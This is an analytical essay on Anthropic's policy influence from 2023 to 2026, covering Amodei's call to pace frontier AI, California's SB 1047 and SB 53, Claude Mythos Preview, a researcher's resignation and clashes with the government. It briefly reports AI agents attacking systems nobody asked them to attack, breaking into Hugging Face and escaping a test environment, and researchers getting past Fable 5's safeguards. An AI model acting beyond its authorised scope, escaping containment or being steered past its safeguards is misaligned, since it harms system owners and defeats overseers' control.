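On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He wanted frontier developers to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Anthropic immediately committed to doing so. He also wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

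Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products, so Amodei asked Washington for a narrow waiver that would let rival companies talk about safety. According to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei wrote that governments only needed to permit the talks, not take part in them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to pace frontier development and promised to give evaluators the same access.

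The waiver gives Anthropic a reason to be at the frontier that was not in the 2023 testimony. A professor can warn Congress and an outside laboratory can test a model, but only a company that trains frontier models can promise to train them more slowly. Anthropic would be able to join the agreement as well as warn about the danger. This may be a better reason for being at the frontier than any demonstration, but it is partly circular, because every company that joins the frontier is one more whose consent the others need.

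Critics suspected self-interest. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The article describes the companies as asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, whereas Amodei had proposed a narrow one.

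The suspicion is reasonable, because an agreed slowdown tends to protect whoever is ahead when it begins. Amodei himself wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He was right about the legal danger, though. Within days, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow AI down. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver. The allegation may fail, but lawyers at any of these companies now have a reason to advise against joining talks about a slowdown.

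By 30 November, Amodei was asking for legal requirements as well as permission. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, and limit the general pace of progress and the use of AI to improve AI. Anthropic also adopted some limits itself. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, whereas Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. As in version 3 of the RSP, Anthropic does what it thinks it can manage alone and asks for the rest to apply to everyone.

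### What stayed constant

Since 2023, Anthropic's leaders have claimed that they see further ahead than outsiders and so have a duty to warn them. They have consistently asked for controls on the chip supply chain and for government capacity to test models, but their position on compulsory tests has changed. They strongly supported them in 2023, favored transparency and voluntary testing in 2025, and returned to compulsory tests in 2026, when Amodei thought politicians were ready.

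Amodei's view of how close to the frontier Anthropic should be has changed too. In 2022, he wanted to work reasonably close to the state of the art without racing ahead. In November 2026, he wrote that the race to the top works better for the leading company, because it can pull the others up with more force. He acknowledged that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and said that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Anthropic now has a reason to lead, whereas a company that only has to stay close to the frontier can let others set the pace. The faster Anthropic goes to stay ahead, the more it needs the slowdown it is asking governments to arrange.

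## Has building frontier models brought Anthropic influence?

Access is easy to observe, because officials announce whom they meet. It is harder to tell whether they believed what they heard, and harder still whether they acted on it. Anthropic's record of getting access, being believed and prompting action varies across three episodes: two California bills, the model Claude Mythos Preview, and a researcher's resignation in September 2026.

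### Two California bills

SB 1047, a 2024 bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, would have made developers of the most expensive models write and follow safety plans, and would have let the state's attorney general sue those that did not. In July, Anthropic told Wiener in a letter that it would support the bill if he amended it. Anthropic wanted the state to hold companies liable for catastrophes rather than penalise them beforehand for poor plans. It also wanted him to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models.

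In August, legislators removed the agency and much of the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Wiener said he had accepted several but not all of Anthropic's proposals. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but Anthropic was not certain. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Anthropic had access to the bill's author, who rewrote parts of the text in response to its objections. But it used this influence to weaken the state's power to act before a catastrophe, which is odd for a company that builds frontier models partly to warn of catastrophes. Anthropic argued that it was too early for detailed rules, much as Amodei later did in defending transparency laws. A milder bill also seemed more likely to pass.

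Many other people and organizations were involved with the bill. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, co-sponsored it, and Hinton and Bengio supported it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. In *Anthropic Against Itself*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht calls Anthropic the only major AI company that did not reject the bill outright, although Elon Musk, who owned the frontier developer xAI, publicly backed it.

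Leicht also describes a kind of influence that Clark did not mention to Vox. When a company supports a law that would regulate it, wavering politicians can tell themselves that the law cannot be so bad for the industry. Neither a university department nor a company too small for the law to cover can offer this reassurance. So being a frontier developer helps, but a company needs only to be large enough for the law to apply to it, and does not need the best model.

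After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice, and Wiener built his next bill, SB 53, largely on their report. SB 53 is a transparency law that requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, but they need no approval before releasing a model. Wiener dropped an earlier requirement for independent audits. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, while several technology trade groups opposed it, and Newsom signed it three weeks later.

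Anthropic's clearest effect in California was on an earlier bill that failed. SB 53 became law, but Anthropic's support came late, and the governor's own advisers had already recommended the bill's main idea. Leicht suspects that it would have passed without Anthropic's support because of political conditions.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic gave about fifty organisations access to the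 model so they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

Clark had described this kind of demonstration in 2023, and outsiders could verify this one. The maintainers of OpenBSD and FFmpeg fixed the flaws.

The British government also tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the government's AI Security Institute, reports that the model succeeded at 73 per cent of expert-level hacking tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours, and it did so in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would get into a well-defended system.

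The Trump administration at first showed little patience with concerns about AI safety. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked an order by President Biden that had told companies to share safety test results with the government before release. In the spring of 2026, his officials began discussing a government review of new models. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the change to Mythos Preview, although its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), an NPR report, also links the reversal to the model.

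Officials' behaviour is better evidence that they believed the warning, because governments do not usually try to restrict a product over its advertising. According to Platformer, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to the model from about 50 companies to 120, mainly on security grounds. The National Security Agency was using the model to look for flaws in Microsoft's products.

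Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. Developers may let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days. The scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes ten weeks of close work with the government as officials developed the approach behind the order. But David Sacks had more say over the order's final terms. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports, citing an unnamed source, that Sacks secured the shorter period and kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted it compulsory. Sacks had no frontier model, but he still advised Trump after recently leaving his post as the White House's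 AI czar, and Trump was not keen on the stricter draft either.

Mythos Preview is the best evidence so far for the policy argument. It probably put testing back on the federal agenda, or at least put it there sooner, but it did not lead to the compulsory tests that Amodei called for in the same month.

### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic after four months, wrote on X that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years at the two companies. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger, who still leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), agreed with him and put the chance that AI would kill humanity within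 ten years at more than 10 per cent. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that Hubinger admitted Anthropic had no plan yet.

Dozens of members of Congress called for action. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) lists several of their ideas, including a compulsory "kill switch", a select committee on AI, and a pause in the development of advanced AI. Republican leaders in the House showed no sign of urgency, and the House had four working days left before the November elections. One senior Democrat thought Coxon was wrong and said people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

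The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) describes something more concrete, a bill by Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune that would let regulators demand safety tests and block catastrophically dangerous models. The bill would be close to what Amodei wanted. But a day earlier, Solender had found lawmakers only at the stage of "concepts of a plan", and did not mention the bill. At the end of November, Amodei was still outlining the law he hoped for.

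Anthropic can hardly claim the episode as a success for its strategy, since Coxon was accusing the company, and he was persuasive partly because he gave up his shares to speak. But his warning does support the idea that early information is valuable. People listened to him and Hubinger because they worked where these models are made, though either could have gained that authority at OpenAI, as Coxon partly did.

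Amodei had given similar warnings for years with much less effect, which suggests that timing mattered. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes Washington as "already rattled" by this when Coxon resigned. Anthropic had disclosed an escape from a test environment within about a week of OpenAI's announcement. A legislator alarmed in September may have been reacting to the break-in, to Coxon or to both. If the break-in mattered most, an accident at a competitor moved Congress, and that accident did not depend on Anthropic having a frontier model.

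### Pressure from the government

Frontier models also give governments a reason to pressure the companies that build them. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude without Anthropic's restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. After months of talks, Anthropic refused to lift them, and in March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a risk to the military's supply chain under two laws. This label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

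Courts have disagreed about the government's two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). Anthropic was considering an appeal to the full court.

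The majority in Washington accepted Hegseth's concern that "overly constrained" models might shut down during a military operation. Anthropic's caution, which was supposed to make it trustworthy, became a reason to exclude it. But as some officials phased out its models, others were helping agencies get Mythos Preview because they needed it.

The second confrontation followed in June. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 to the public, and had given a few trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On 12 June, the government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it cut off everyone.

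A report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify some software flaws, prompted the order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the order a misunderstanding and says the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. The company later tested several older models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and reported that each could reproduce the one attack in the Amazon report.

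Officials lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. By then, Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also stopped harmless requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help test them, and a large amount of computing power. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the result a "fragile truce" and says that open hostility with the administration could threaten Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public.

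Anthropic had the model, the test results and years of contact with officials, but it could not quickly persuade them that a particular danger was small. Officials had believed its warning about Mythos Preview in April, but they had good reason to be more sceptical in June, when the company was defending a product it wanted to sell.

The directive affected Anthropic because its models were among the most capable in the world, and other frontier developers felt similar pressure. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a few approved customers after a government request. The Pentagon dispute is less clear evidence of this, since any supplier can quarrel with a customer over terms, but the military could have replaced a mediocre model with little dispute.

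### Whether opponents believe Anthropic

Sacks began attacking the company well before the Pentagon did. At a conference in Berkeley in October 2025, Clark compared humanity to a child afraid of shapes in a dark room. When people turn on the light to look at AI, he said, they find that the shapes are real creatures. He wanted the public to press companies for more information about their systems. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was running a regulatory capture strategy, spreading fear to shape regulation to its own advantage. He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups.

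Amodei answered in a public statement a week later. He listed areas where Anthropic agreed with the administration and pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so the company would gain little by harming them.

On SB 53, Amodei had the better argument. The law mostly required what Anthropic already did, so Anthropic had to change little, but the companies that might have found compliance harder were large rivals such as Meta, not start-ups. The charge of self-interest is more plausible for export controls on chips, which hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and for compulsory testing, which a company worth nearly a trillion dollars can afford more easily than a newcomer can. Self-interest gives opponents a reason to discount Anthropic's evidence, though it does not make either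 policy wrong.

Leicht takes this problem more seriously than the charge of deliberate fearmongering, which he thinks is exaggerated. He argues that Anthropic is trying to be a neutral authority on what AI does, an advocate for particular policies and a political dissenter from the Trump administration, and that it cannot be all three at once. If a company wants a law, opponents who doubt its facts will suspect it of publishing only the most alarming ones. The company may then look for even more alarming findings to overcome their doubts. Anthropic's dissent from the administration adds a partisan reason to distrust it.

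He proposes that Anthropic do less politics, because he thinks its information is hardest to replace. After a cyberattack, for example, somebody has to establish that AI was involved, and the developer can see how people used the model. He also expects companies to keep some of their most capable models for internal use, where outsiders could not observe a near-disaster. He thinks warnings about such incidents are more credible from a company because they run against its interest.

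That is a good argument for having somebody honest at a frontier developer, though a legal duty to report could do much the same. Leicht was writing before Mythos Preview, which partly supports his view. Anthropic's political position did hurt the company, as he had warned. But officials whose own government was fighting Anthropic in court still believed its evidence about software flaws, probably because they could check it. His argument is stronger for claims that outsiders cannot check, such as how close a model is to helping somebody make a biological weapon.

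### Whether Anthropic says what it thinks

Anthropic's access to policymakers does little for the public if the company asks for less than it believes necessary. In 2023, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic did not call for strict enough rules, and his complaint fits 2025 better than it fit 2023. In September 2025, Amodei told an audience in Washington that he saw a 25 per cent chance of things going really, really badly with AI. At the time, Anthropic was mainly asking legislators to make companies publish their safety procedures. A legislator who heard both could reasonably have doubted that the risk was that high or that the request was enough.

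The AI safety campaigner Mikhail Samin goes further in *Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy* (2025), arguing that the company presents itself as a supporter of regulation while working to weaken it. His examples include SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act, a bill on frontier models. Clark had said that the RAISE Act could impose multimillion-dollar fines on smaller companies for minor technical violations, but the bill was aimed at developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. Samin calls Clark's statement a lie. Establishing that would require knowing what Clark believed, but the statement was at least misleading, and Clark was the person responsible for Anthropic's credibility with legislators.

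There is also evidence on the other side. In June 2025, Amodei argued in The New York Times against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the White House and much of the industry supported. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Anthropic also kept its restrictions on weapons and surveillance even though dropping them would have saved it a great deal of money. Hubinger could say publicly that the company had no plan for controlling AI more capable than people.

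Anthropic has been fairly open about the danger but more cautious about the remedy. Clark's reason, given in his newsletter, was that asking for strong measures too early could provoke a backlash. This may be sound tactics, but a company with customers, investors and a Pentagon contract also has more to lose from a backlash than a think tank, which can ask for what it wants and leave the compromising to others. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic was cautious for tactical reasons or because it had more to lose.

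### What would have happened anyway

Whether building frontier models gave Anthropic influence depends on what would have happened if it had not built them, which nobody can observe. The answer also varies with the alternative chosen for comparison. If Anthropic had stayed two years behind the frontier, it might still have lobbied Wiener, but it could not have shown anyone Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had never existed, its researchers might have stayed at OpenAI and given the same warnings there, or been ignored.

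Mythos Preview is the case where we can guess most carefully how much difference Anthropic made. The AI Security Institute found that models' hacking skills were already improving rapidly and thought it likely that more models with these abilities would follow. Another developer would probably have alarmed Washington eventually, so Anthropic's contribution was to do it earlier and to give defenders a head start by holding the model back. Even a few months may matter a great deal when software everywhere needs repair. But if competition from Anthropic also sped up the whole field, some of the time gained only made up for time the company had helped to lose.

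The people best placed to describe Anthropic's influence have reasons to exaggerate it. Anthropic uses that influence to justify building frontier models, and Sacks wanted someone to blame for state regulation. He credited Anthropic with more power over legislatures than the history of SB 1047 and SB 53 supports. Wiener gave stronger evidence than Anthropic or Sacks when he acknowledged accepting Anthropic's amendments, because he named specific changes that anyone could compare with the bill's text. Few officials have explained so precisely why they changed their minds about AI, and most of Anthropic's briefings took place in private.
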